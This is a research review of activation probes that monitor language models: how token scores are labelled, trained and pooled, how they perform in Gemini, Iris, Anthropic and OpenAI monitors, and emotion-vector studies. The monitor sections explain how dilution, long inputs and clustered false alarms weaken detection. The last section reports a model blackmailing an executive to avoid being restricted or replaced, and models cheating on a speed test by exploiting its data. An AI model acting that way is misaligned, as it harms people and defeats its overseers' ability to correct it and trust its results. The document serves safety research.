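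In the model that Duszenko examined most closely, 87% of sycophantic responses had at least one sycophantic anchor, while only 13% of correct responses had a sentence that raised accuracy by as much. Duszenko infers that sycophancy depends on single sentences while correct reasoning is spread over many. Base rates may explain the difference more simply. The model resisted the user in 408 of 509 conversations, so a fresh continuation would usually be correct, which leaves little room for any sentence to raise accuracy by 50 points.

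The number of anchors is also oddly high, at 1,462 in 101 sycophantic responses, or about 14 per response. Accuracy can fall by 50 points only twice unless it recovers in between, so either it repeatedly fell and recovered or many of the labels are noise. A sentence that causes sycophancy also needn't be sycophantic itself. For example, mentioning the tsunami was harmless until the model used it as a reason to agree.

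### Training token scores from a coarser label

Labeling every token takes a lot of work, and it takes less work to train token scores from a label for a longer text. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* describes such problems as multiple-instance learning, in which a response is a "bag" of tokens with a single label. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which covers filters for harmful exchanges with Claude models, explains why copying the label to every token doesn't work well. If two responses open with the same harmless words and only one of them turns harmful, the copied labels would train the probe to give those opening words a 50% probability of harm.

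The paper's remedy is a softmax-weighted loss. If *zₜ* is the probe's score at token *t*, σ is the logistic function and *y* is the label for the whole text, the loss is

Σₜ wₜ BCE(y, σ(zₜ)), where wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ).

The tokens that already score highest therefore count most. The temperature τ sets how much more they count. As τ approaches zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and when τ is very large, all tokens count equally.

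Suppose a response has three tokens, "Take about 900", and 900 is an invented dosage. The probe currently gives the tokens scores of −2, 0 and 2. If the weights are held fixed, the push on each score is its weight times the gap between the label and the predicted probability. The table compares equal weights with softmax weights at τ = 1, first for a response labeled dishonest and then for a response labeled honest that has the same scores.

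| Token | Score | Softmax weight | Push up if dishonest: equal weights | Push up if dishonest: softmax | Push down if honest: equal weights | Push down if honest: softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | −2 | 0.016 | 0.294 | 0.014 | 0.040 | 0.002 |
| about | 0 | 0.117 | 0.167 | 0.059 | 0.167 | 0.059 |
| 900 | 2 | 0.867 | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.294 | 0.763 |

With equal weights, the dishonest label raises the score of the harmless word "Take" most, because the probe's score there is furthest from the label. With softmax weights, it raises the score of "900" most and barely changes the score of "Take". If the response is honest, the high score at "900" is a false alarm, and the softmax loss lowers it more than twice as strongly as equal weighting would.

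In an experiment with Claude Sonnet 4, *Constitutional Classifiers++* combined this loss with averaging the scores over 16 neighboring tokens. The probe blocked attacks best with both changes and worst with neither.

However, the weights come from the probe's own scores, so the method can settle on the wrong tokens. If every dishonest response in the training data happens to mention a bank and no honest one does, a high score on "bank" lowers the loss just as well as a high score on the lie, because each label applies to the whole response.

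### Passage labels against conversation labels

The largest experiment compares labels for passages with labels for whole conversations. In November 2026, Reflection AI presented the Iris Cyber Probe, which detects attempts to use a language model for cyberattacks. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained the probe on activations from the company's model, Beam, as it read more than 52,000 conversations. Half were longer than 18,600 tokens, and many included tool use.

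A language model divided each conversation into passages, each containing one request, action or explanation. It classified every passage with a fixed set of policy questions, using only the conversation up to that point, and left a passage unlabeled if the outcome was uncertain. This produced 1,041,072 labeled training passages, 22% of them harmful. A passage could include both a harmful command and the reasoning that led to it, so an alert during the reasoning counted as correct. The labels therefore don't identify the exact token at which harm begins.

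The probe is recurrent and has about 350,000 parameters. At each token, it compresses Beam's activation into 64 numbers and uses them to update a memory of 128 numbers, from which it computes a score. Each score therefore depends on the current token and on what the memory has kept from earlier ones. Training uses the softmax-weighted loss within each passage. When the probe ran on an additional processor during generation, it slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%.

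The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data, while Kimi K3, a language model that judged the text of each passage, detected 72.7%. Both used thresholds that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. In the test data, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless conversations and 10.8% of harmless passages.

To isolate the effect of the labels, Alfano and colleagues trained three pairs of recurrent probes, each pair at a different learning rate. Both probes in a pair used the same layer of Beam, architecture and initial weights. One learned from passage labels, and the other from a single label per conversation that recorded whether it contained any harmful passage. The second probe applied the softmax weights over the entire conversation. The scores below are AUROCs restricted to false-positive rates of up to 10% and rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1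 is perfect.

| Learning rate | Training labels | User requests | Model's assistance | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | Passage | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| 0.0003 | Conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |
| 0.001 | Passage | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| 0.001 | Conversation | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |
| 0.003 | Passage | 0.889 | 0.843 | 0.939 |
| 0.003 | Conversation | 0.596 | 0.624 | 0.950 |

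Probes trained on passage labels were far better at locating harm, while probes trained on conversation labels were slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any. Training on conversation labels doesn't teach a probe to lower its score when a harmful conversation turns to something harmless. It may even favor keeping the score high, since any clue to the type of conversation helps predict the label.

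The activations were the same in each pair, so the difference comes from what the probes learned to extract, not from how Beam represents harm. The amount of supervision also differed, with about 20 passage labels for every conversation label. A test with equal numbers of labels would show how much of the improvement comes from marking where the harm is.

Even the probe with passage labels responded partly to the conversation as a whole. At the 5% setting, it flagged 21.0% of the harmless passages in harmful conversations, but only 0.80% of the passages in entirely harmless ones. Some of these alerts may be correct, because the researchers inspected them and found that many of the passages seemed to contain harm that the labeling had missed.

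The first alert fell within the first harmful passage in 56% of the harmful conversations. It came earlier in 10% and later in 28%, and 6% had no alert. In a replay of 1,282 successful attacks on Beam, the probe flagged 1,171 before the answer began and only 24 more during it. Because the probe caught most attacks without the answer, this test provides little evidence of how well it recognizes misconduct in what the model writes.

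Alfano and colleagues also tested whether a probe does better when it can use earlier tokens. At ranking passages, a probe that used only the current token scored 0.835, the recurrent probe scored 0.884, and an attention probe over all the text so far scored 0.786. For whole conversations, the scores were much closer, at 0.939, 0.950 and 0.930 respectively. Much of the information was therefore available at single tokens, and averaging over a long history made it harder to locate. The researchers tuned each probe separately, so the current-token probe also used a different layer from the other two.

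These results are limited evidence about traits, because a request for help with an attack is the user's behavior, and the model's assistance may be a mistake rather than a settled tendency. The probe scored 0.698 on real deployment data and purchased examples when trained only on synthetic conversations, and 0.836 when trained on a mixture. On short, isolated requests, text classifiers did better than the probe at low false-positive rates.

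*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* (Zhou, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) applies a linear probe for signs of misalignment to each token separately, and takes the token labels from annotated passages. Of the earlier probes that Alfano and colleagues list, this one is the closest to a test of the model's own traits.

### What a localized score can prove

A probe could fire only on false words even if the model represents dishonesty at every token of a response, so we can't conclude from its scores that the representation is local. Suppose every token of a dishonest response carries a signal of 1 for dishonesty, and every name or number in any text carries a signal of 1 for being a factual detail. A linear probe that adds the two signals and fires above 1.5 would fire only on the names and numbers in dishonest responses.

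Responses that mix true and false details are a better test, because this probe would flag both. Obeso and colleagues' long answers contain such mixtures, but their AUROCs pool entities from many answers, so their probes may have succeeded partly by recognizing answers in which most entities are invented. Ranking entities only against others in the same answer would remove that possibility. The Iris results come closer to that comparison. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 21.0% of the harmless ones in the same conversations, so it clearly did more than recognize the conversation.

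Because the answers in the forum experiment were paired, no signal could start before the first false word. But the probe had to learn to stop firing after the false word, and it could have done so by learning which kinds of words Haiku tended to mark.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how easily a probe learns arbitrary labels. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe to predict it. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random labels with 71.2%. A probe with one hidden layer was barely better at parts of speech (97.3%) but memorized the random labels much better (92.8%).

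*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random labels make an unnatural task, because each word always has the same label and the best strategy is to memorize it. This matters for honesty because the same word, such as "Paris", can be true in one sentence and false in another. In a fairer control, every marked word would appear just as often as a true word elsewhere in the data, so memorizing words would not help.

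The forum post suggests shifting every label by one token and training a new probe, a more direct test that the experimenter didn't run. If the new probe fires on the word after each lie as accurately as the old one fired on the lie, the labels determined where the old probe fired. If the new probe is much less accurate, the activation at the false word contains information that the next word's activation lacks.

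Activations also contain information about neighboring words, which complicates tests that shift a probe's labels. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on single activations to identify nearby tokens, from three positions back to one position ahead. The probes could recover preceding tokens, so a probe with shifted labels might succeed just by detecting the previous word. But at the last token of a name or a long word, this information faded within the first few layers, so a shifted probe might fail there for reasons unrelated to honesty. An experimenter could allow for both effects by also shifting the labels of a neutral property, such as "this word is a city". The results would suggest that falsehood is especially local only if probe performance dropped more for falsehood than for cities.

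Moving the labels one token later tests whether the information is still present after the false word, and moving them one token earlier tests whether it is present beforehand. The second test requires text that the model wrote itself.

These controls are easiest to interpret with a linear probe that uses one token at a time. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a sufficiently powerful probe can recover anything computable from the input. For example, a recurrent probe could detect a lie, store that result in its own memory and flag it one token later, even if the language model had kept no record of it.

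Shifting the labels also can't correct a label that describes the wrong thing. Many deception probes learn to detect whether the instruction was deceptive, on the assumption that the model lied whenever it was. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often labels based on the instruction match labels based on whether the model lied, when honest and deceptive instructions are equally common. If a model lies in 10% of cases under an honest instruction and 60% under a deceptive one, the labels match in ½(0.9 + 0.6), or 75%, of cases. In one of the paper's controls, probes could still distinguish the two kinds of instruction even when the inserted responses stated nothing. Labels on individual tokens would expose such a probe only if they marked actual lies and used honest statements under deceptive instructions as negative examples.

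## Monitors that score long conversations token by token

Most probe experiments use texts of a few hundred tokens, but a monitor on real traffic may have to judge a conversation of a million tokens. At that length, averaging the token scores and taking their maximum both cause problems.

Suppose a probe gives every harmless token a score of 0 and each of 20 tokens in a harmful request a score of 1. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the mean score is 0.1. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is 0.00002, which is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

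An alarm that goes off when any single token passes a threshold avoids this dilution, but each extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing the threshold and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100,000 tokens is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%.

Neighboring tokens share a context and a subject, so false alarms come in clusters. If they came in runs of ten tokens, the same per-token rate would produce an average of only 0.1 runs per 100,000 tokens, and the chance of at least one false alarm in that many tokens would fall to about 10%. False alarms also cluster in certain conversations, so a discussion of computer security may set off dozens and a recipe none. A developer therefore can't use a monitor's per-token error rate to calculate how many conversations it will wrongly flag, and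 has to measure that number on whole conversations.

As a text gets longer, dilution weakens the mean much faster than false alarms weaken the maximum. If the noise is normally distributed, about one token in 1,000 exceeds 3.1 standard deviations and about one in a million exceeds 4.8, so a threshold on the maximum has to rise by only about half when a text grows from 1,000 tokens to a million. With the mean, the separation between harmful and harmless text shrinks with the square root of the length, so the same number of harmful tokens would each need a signal about 32 times stronger. Real scores probably include more extreme values than a normal distribution, since harmless text can contain the same words as an attack, so this calculation overstates the maximum's advantage.

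### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems when they built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes use activations from a middle layer of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

The team trained most of the probes on 3,175 short prompts and conversations, each with one label. To make long test inputs, they surrounded coding requests with code from public repositories until the harmless inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. They made long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They set the alarm thresholds without any long inputs.

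They compared several ways of pooling token scores. The first is an exponential moving average, from an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. If sₜ is a linear probe's score at token *t*, the average is

mₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) mₜ₋₁, with m₀ = 0,

and the score for the text is the highest mₜ. With α = 0.5, the newest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on, so the last four tokens together have 94%.

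The team's MultiMax probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector yₜ. It has several learned value vectors, v₁ to v_H, one for each head. Its score is

f = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ · yₜ),

so each head contributes its highest-scoring token, and different heads can pick different tokens.

The rolling-window probe is an attention probe that covers only *w* tokens at a time. For one head, the score of the window ending at token *t* is

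rₜ = Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ)(v · yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q · yⱼ), where j runs from t − w + 1 to t,

and the score for the text is the highest rₜ. The team used ten heads and a window of ten tokens.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 1.05% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 1.01% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
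| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 0.3% |
| Rolling window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% | 0.6% |

The mean probe failed almost completely, as the dilution calculation predicts. An attention probe can give harmful tokens more weight than ordinary ones, but the difference must be far larger in a long text. For 20 harmful tokens to get half the total weight, each needs 49 times the weight of an ordinary token in a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 50,000 times in a text of a million. Training on short prompts does little to produce such a large difference.

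When the team added long inputs to the training data, the attention probe missed only 1.34% of long attacks. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these attacks, and the probe's design was adequate to use it. But the activations for the long inputs didn't fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

Adding text can never lower a MultiMax score, which explains both its low miss rate and its false alarms. But false alarms rose less with length than they would if tokens were independent. MultiMax flagged 0.3% of harmless short prompts. Even if those prompts averaged 10,000 tokens, independence would predict false alarms on about 24% of inputs 90 times as long. The actual rate was 7.76%. Clustering of the tokens that trigger false alarms could explain the difference, but repository code may also resemble an attack less than a user's request does.

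The rate of false alarms also depended on how the team trained the probe. When they trained a probe with attention and used the maximum only for testing, it flagged 43.97% of harmless long inputs. Training with the maximum trains a probe to lower the highest score in each harmless prompt, which attention training doesn't do directly. But a MultiMax probe with 20 heads flagged 82.14% of the harmless long inputs despite being trained with the maximum. Results for such probes varied widely between training runs, and the team kept whichever of 100 runs did best on short validation data.

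The rolling window limits dilution because a harmful token's score is averaged with at most nine others, however long the text is. It also limits false alarms because a stray high score is usually averaged with lower scores around it. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the mean probe missed 229, the rolling-window probe missed 7 and MultiMax missed 1. Of 812 harmless long inputs, the mean probe flagged 4, the rolling-window probe flagged 10 and MultiMax flagged 63.

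Kramár and colleagues chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments, though it didn't clearly outperform the alternatives. They also searched about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. The search arrived at maximum pooling independently, and its final design performed about as well overall as the rolling window. Long inputs were also difficult for monitors that work from text. When prompted to classify the long attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of them and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41%.

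The results are also evidence about whether a representation of harmful intent persists. In some long attacks, the harmful request came first and hundreds of thousands of tokens of code followed. If the request had left a strong signal at every later token in the direction the mean probe measured, the mean would have stayed high. The probe missed nearly all of these inputs, so either the signal faded or it continued in a form the probe couldn't detect. The rolling window succeeded, which shows that some stretch of about ten tokens usually contained enough evidence.

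Short windows did worse on conversations whose harmful purpose became clear only over several turns. The rolling-window probe missed 26.25% of these and flagged 11.48% of similar but harmless conversations. The moving average missed only 5.41% but flagged 75.41% of the harmless ones, so it seems to have responded to suspicious-sounding passages regardless of the conversation's purpose.

### Smoothing and labels at Anthropic and OpenAI

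Other developers also limit how much distant text can dilute a score. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a linear probe, as Cunningham and colleagues did, but its probe combines activations from every layer, according to Kramár and colleagues. Alfano and colleagues, who compared several monitor designs, report that it smooths scores with a rolling mean or a moving average and is trained on a label for each turn of a conversation.

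The softmax-weighted loss in that system focuses training on the highest-scoring tokens. The system also averages scores over 16 tokens, so several neighboring tokens must score high together and one odd word is less likely to set off an alarm.

OpenAI presented its own activation monitor in November 2026. Alfano and colleagues describe it as a small neural network at each token, followed by attention pooling with decay, also with a label for each turn. Decay means that a token's weight shrinks as the conversation moves on. One way to achieve this is to keep two running sums and multiply both by a constant γ before adding each new token:

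Nₜ = γ Nₜ₋₁ + exp(q · yₜ)(v · yₜ), Dₜ = γ Dₜ₋₁ + exp(q · yₜ), scoreₜ = Nₜ / Dₜ.

With γ = 1, this is an ordinary attention probe over all tokens so far. Setting γ to 0.99 halves a token's weight after 69 more tokens, so mainly the last few hundred tokens dilute the signal from a harmful passage.

| Monitor | Computation at each token | Use of neighboring tokens | What each label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
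| Google's Gemini probe | Small neural network | Attention over 10 tokens, then the maximum | A whole input |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Linear | Rolling mean or moving average | A turn |
| OpenAI's monitor | Small neural network | Attention with decay | A turn |
| Iris Cyber Probe | Small neural network | Recurrent memory | A passage |

Finer labels may reduce the need for smoothing. When Alfano and colleagues tuned the Iris probe, it did better on validation data without a moving window than with one that averaged over four tokens. The same was true of their probe with no memory, so Iris's recurrent memory can't be the whole explanation. However, they tried only these two window lengths and trained on over a million labeled passages.

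No common test compares the four designs, which monitor different models for different kinds of harm. In the Iris experiments, attention over the whole conversation located harm poorly, but that version had neither a window nor decay, so the result is weak evidence about Google's or OpenAI's monitor.

### What it costs to score every token

Scoring each token takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. The Iris probe has about 350,000 parameters, while Beam uses 23 billion for each token, so the probe adds roughly 0.0015% to the computation. Pooling takes little memory. A moving average needs one stored number, a rolling window needs the last few tokens, and Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe needs only a running numerator and denominator for each head.

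Moving activations and waiting for scores added more overhead. When the Iris probe shared a processor with Beam and 64 people were using the model at once, total output fell by 4.8%. The median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the system held back each token until its score arrived. Running the probe on a fifth processor almost eliminated the loss of output, but output per processor was about 20% lower than with four processors and no probe.

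Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes software that runs probes inside the programs that serve language models. A probe can run inline, which means that generation waits for its verdict. The time this adds to each step is approximately

Σ m (t_c + t_p),

where the sum covers the different probes, *m* is the number of activations a probe needs at that step, t_c is the time to copy one and t_p is the time to score it. If a probe uses three layers and copying and scoring take 0.1 milliseconds each, it adds 0.6 milliseconds per token, or 0.3 seconds over a 500-token response.

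vLLM, a widely used serving program, processes tokens from many requests together, so pausing one request to wait for a probe also holds up the rest of the batch, which can include other users' requests. vLLM also finishes the current step before it checks whether to stop a request, so Khatri expects at least one more token after the one that triggers an alarm.

A probe can instead run separately while the model continues to write. This adds no delay, but some harmful text may reach the user before the probe has scored it. If the probe falls behind, the software discards the oldest waiting activations by default. Losing a few activations hardly affects an average over a long conversation, but it could remove most of a signal that spans only ten tokens.

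Probes take little compute, so they are useful as a first filter even when most of their alarms are false. If one long input in 10,000 were an attack, the rolling-window probe, at its error rates, would raise about 97 correct alarms and 12,300 false ones per million inputs. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a cascade, in which a language model checks the inputs with intermediate probe scores. The cascade used Gemini 2.5 Flash on fewer than 10% of inputs and had a lower error than Flash alone, although the error bars overlapped. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed cascades that start with a probe.

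### Choosing a threshold and a window

A monitor's threshold should be set using conversations as long as those it will score. At the same threshold, MultiMax looked excellent on short prompts but produced many false alarms on long ones. Subject matter can affect the false alarm rate as much as length does. With its thresholds fixed, the Iris probe flagged 6.9% of harmless conversations in deployment data but 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of which reached a million tokens.

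The threshold also depends on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Kramár and colleagues gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. When they raised this to 50 times, the rolling-window probe flagged 0.37% of harmless long inputs instead of 1.23%, but missed 9.96% of long attacks instead of 3.03%.

A stricter threshold can reduce detection of harmful passages more than detection of harmful conversations. When Alfano and colleagues lowered the target share of harmless conversations flagged from 5% to 1%, the share of harmful conversations that their probe detected fell from 94.1% to 80.2%, and the share of harmful passages it detected fell from 93.1% to 65.0%. One passage above the threshold is enough to flag a conversation, so a monitor can flag a harmful conversation and still miss many of the harmful passages in it.

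The best smoothing window depends on how many consecutive tokens carry the signal. Suppose *k* neighboring tokens each raise the score by δ, and every token has independent noise of σ. A window of *w* tokens separates the harmful passage from harmless text by

δ√w / σ if w ≤ k, and kδ / (σ√w) if w ≥ k.

The separation is greatest when the window is as long as the signal. A ten-token window works best for a ten-token phrase, but it achieves only about a third of the possible separation when the signal is at a single token or runs through 100 tokens. A monitor for several kinds of behavior may therefore need windows of several lengths.

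Smoothing also delays alarms. If scores jump from 0 to 1 when harm begins and the threshold is just over one half, the moving average with α = 0.5 passes it at the second high-scoring token, a ten-token mean at the sixth and a 16-token mean at the ninth. The delay matters little for a long request that the monitor checks before the model answers, but it may matter for a command that an AI agent is about to run.

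An early alarm may correctly predict where a conversation is going, or later text may show that it was a mistake. For example, a request may look like an attack at first and then turn out to be about a system that the user owns. If the monitor uses the maximum score over the whole text, nothing that follows can cancel the alarm, whereas a current score with decay can fall again. Developers could use an early alarm to pause generation and request a second check, and block only if that check confirms the alarm. The Gemini study covered only inputs, so it doesn't show how well this would work during a response.

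### What a highlighted token means

Some monitors show reviewers the tokens at which the score passed the threshold. In one synthetic transcript from Alfano and colleagues, a user described destroying billing records as a routine cleanup. The probe did not flag the user's request for a list of what they would wipe, but it flagged the request to overwrite the data, and later the model's reasoning and command. The highlighting pointed to the right part of the transcript, although a text monitor had flagged neither passage.

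A highlight marks where the evidence so far became strong enough to raise an alarm, but the cause may lie earlier. With a ten-token rolling window, the alarm comes at the window's last token even if the suspicious word was the first. A probe with recurrent memory can respond to something much further back. A MultiMax score adds the peaks of several heads, which may fall on different tokens, so there may be no single token to highlight. With any probe, the model's attention can bring information from any earlier token into the activation that the probe reads.

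Reviewers therefore shouldn't assume that a highlighted word is the harmful part or that the rest of the text is harmless. They could delete the highlighted passage and run the model and probe again. If the alarm disappears, the score depended on that passage. If it moves to the next sentence, the cause is probably elsewhere in the conversation.

### From harmful requests to honesty

These monitors mainly detect harmful requests and assistance, which often have recognizable content. For example, a request to break into a server usually includes a target or a technique within a few words. But a lie can use the same words as an honest statement, because whether it is a lie depends on what information the model has. A response that misleads by leaving something out may contain no specific words for a monitor to flag.

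Existing results for deception also favor a different pooling rule, since averaging over the whole response worked better than reading a single token in Parrack and colleagues' comparison. Those responses were far shorter than the Gemini inputs, so the contrast may reflect length rather than the difference between deception and cyber misuse. Kramár and colleagues also used Gemma-2-9B to test their designs on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The attention, rolling-window and MultiMax probes all had median AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.94, but these texts were short, and a false answer isn't necessarily a lie.

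Developers have begun to monitor models' own conduct in a similar way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer, automated investigations and a human response. An experimenter could test whether the Gemini results carry over to honesty by placing a single deliberate lie in a very long, otherwise honest conversation that the model wrote itself, then comparing the mean over the whole conversation with windows of different lengths. A second version could instead spread a misleading impression over many true statements. A ten-token window might detect the lie but miss the misleading impression, unless the model represents the deception again at some later token.

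## Following a trait's activation through a response

Researchers can measure a probe's score at every token of a text. A persistent representation would keep the score high through irrelevant words, while a local one would let it drop there and rise again later. The most detailed measurements of this kind track emotions. Others track factuality over the turns of a conversation, or separate the slowly changing part of an activation from the part that changes with each word.

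### Emotion vectors from word to word

Sofroniew and colleagues computed vectors for 171 emotions. For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics without naming the emotion. They averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token on, then averaged across the emotion's stories and subtracted the mean across all emotions. They then removed the directions that explained half of the variance in emotionally neutral text, so that the vectors would respond less to unrelated features.

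The emotion vectors were computed by averaging activations over whole stories, but they were most active at the tokens where a story expressed or implied the emotion. A vector derived from averaged activations can therefore belong to a local representation, even though averaging might seem to favor signals that last through the whole story.

The team also ranked more than 6,000 evaluation transcripts by how active each vector was during the model's turns, and inspected the top 50 for each. In one, a user asked about a contract but had forgotten to attach it. The "surprised" vector was barely active on the request and spiked when the missing file came up in the model's reasoning. In another, a user wanted game features that would get more out of young, low-income players who spent heavily on chance-based mechanics. The "angry" vector stayed active while the model reasoned about the harm and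 subsided when the model offered other help. A local representation can thus stay active throughout a passage if the subject doesn't change. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the vectors behave this way.

The vectors also aren't specific to a particular character. In dialogues, the vector for the current speaker's emotion was nearly the same for the human and the assistant, and it hardly changed when the team replaced both with generic names. The vector for the other speaker's emotion pointed in an almost unrelated direction. A high "angry" score during the assistant's turn therefore comes from a general representation of the current speaker's anger, and the team found no separate representation for the assistant.

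### What late layers carry forward

To test whether a trait's activation persists, one can change an early word and compare activations at identical later words. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a message in which a marriage had been going either "really hard" or "really good", followed by the same sentence about an anniversary party. In early layers, the activation of the "happy" vector differed mainly at the changed word. In late layers, the difference continued at a low level through the shared sentence and became very pronounced at the colon just before the model's reply.

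This is the study's best evidence for some persistence, since the activation at words about a party still partly reflected what came before. However, the state of the marriage is relevant to an anniversary party, so the emotion could matter at those words too. A stricter test would follow the changed word with unrelated text, such as a recipe.

Other comparisons show that a vector's activation depends on the layer. When a user reported taking 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, early layers showed no clear difference at the changed digit, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. When a user said they were *not* feeling an emotion, early layers activated its vector at the emotion word much as they did when the user said they were feeling it, but this activation fell almost to zero by the late layers. A trace from an early layer could therefore look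 local only because that layer mostly represents individual words.

Sofroniew and colleagues compare these results with earlier work by Tigges and colleagues, who found that models represent sentiment along a linear direction and that context such as negation changes the reading.

The team's classifier for a lasting emotional state, which failed on ordinary documents, was also uneven on its own test dialogues:

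| What the character does | Accuracy (chance is 6.7%) |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The classifier did worst on the neutral topic, the closest to a case that distinguishes persistent from local representations. It still did far better than chance, but the introduction to each dialogue described the character's emotion, and the later activations may just have kept a trace of that description.

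### The token just before a reply

Emotion scores at the colon opening the assistant's turn predicted the reply's average score better (r = 0.87) than scores at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). The team had chosen messages whose tone a good reply wouldn't share, so the score at the colon seems to reflect the tone of the coming reply, not just the tone of the user's message.

Post-training also changed the scores at the colon, raising them for emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowering them for "playful" and "exuberant". The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on emotionally challenging prompts. A model can therefore acquire a general tendency that appears at one token in every conversation, even if it doesn't stay active at every token of a reply.

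*Don't Ask* tests how stable such a reading is. It recorded 100 ten-turn conversations for each of eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. It fitted probes for four contrasts, such as sad versus happy and bored versus interested, to activations averaged over whole responses, then applied them to the single header token that opens each of the model's messages. Scores at the headers of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50, so one token with no content of its own carried information that was fairly stable from turn to turn. The shared topic could account for much of this stability, since a conversation about a rejected job application is likely to stay gloomy.

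In separate copies of the conversations, the experimenters inserted a question asking the model to rate, for instance, how happy it was from 0 to 9. The probe score at the next header shifted by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value before an ordinary reply, and the correlation between the two scores was only 0.12. A question about the length of the previous response, which has nothing to do with mood, had almost the same effect, with a median shift of 3.1 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.15.

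The header score seems to depend heavily on what the model is about to write, rather than on a lasting mood, which should persist when the model is asked about length. This fits the result for the colon in Claude. In the cases with a significant positive association, the header score explained 13.6% of the variance in the model's rating, compared with 2.0% for the average score over the preceding response. Part of that 13.6% may reflect a representation of the number itself, because the model computes the rating at that token. The earlier state might also remain available through attention, but the experimenters found no strong evidence that the model used it for its ratings.

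The response averages also drifted over a conversation. From the first turn to the tenth, probe scores for happiness, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations on average, while the models' own ratings of the same states rose. A monitor that uses such a probe might therefore need a different threshold later in a conversation.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Sofroniew and colleagues also linked emotion vectors to misconduct. In one test, the model plays an email assistant and learns that an executive named Kyle is about to restrict or replace it. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The team used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the scenario as a test so often that it didn't blackmail anyone.

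In a transcript that ended in blackmail, activation of the "desperate" vector was low during routine emails and rose sharply at Kyle's plea to keep the affair secret. It rose again as the model read about the coming restrictions, stayed high while the model planned its threat, and dropped when the model answered a friendly email from the chief executive. The first rise came from Kyle's desperation, so a high average over the transcript partly reflects the emails' content.

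The team then ran six versions of the scenario 50 times each. Versions with more blackmail had higher "desperate" scores and lower "calm" scores in the prompt, at the colon before the response and in the response itself. The prompt and the colon are identical in all 50 runs of a version, so scores there can help explain why the versions differ but can't predict which runs of a version will end in blackmail. Scores in the response could predict this, but they partly reflect the text of the threat.

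Steering provides stronger evidence that these directions affect behavior. The team added or subtracted a vector throughout the test, at 5% of the typical size of an activation. The table gives the rates for one blackmail scenario and for one programming task, in which the model could pass a speed test only by exploiting a pattern in the test data.

| Behavior | Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
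|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |
| Cheating on the test | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating on the test | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |

Across seven such programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects don't depend simply on whether the emotion is positive or negative. Adding more of an emotion also doesn't always increase the behavior. A little anger increased blackmail, but with a lot of anger the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. With "desperate" added, the model sometimes cheated while writing calm, methodical prose, so its activations can affect its behavior without showing in the text.

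Because the team steered throughout the test, these results don't show which tokens mattered. The vector might have taken effect at the moment of decision or gradually changed the reasoning that led to it.

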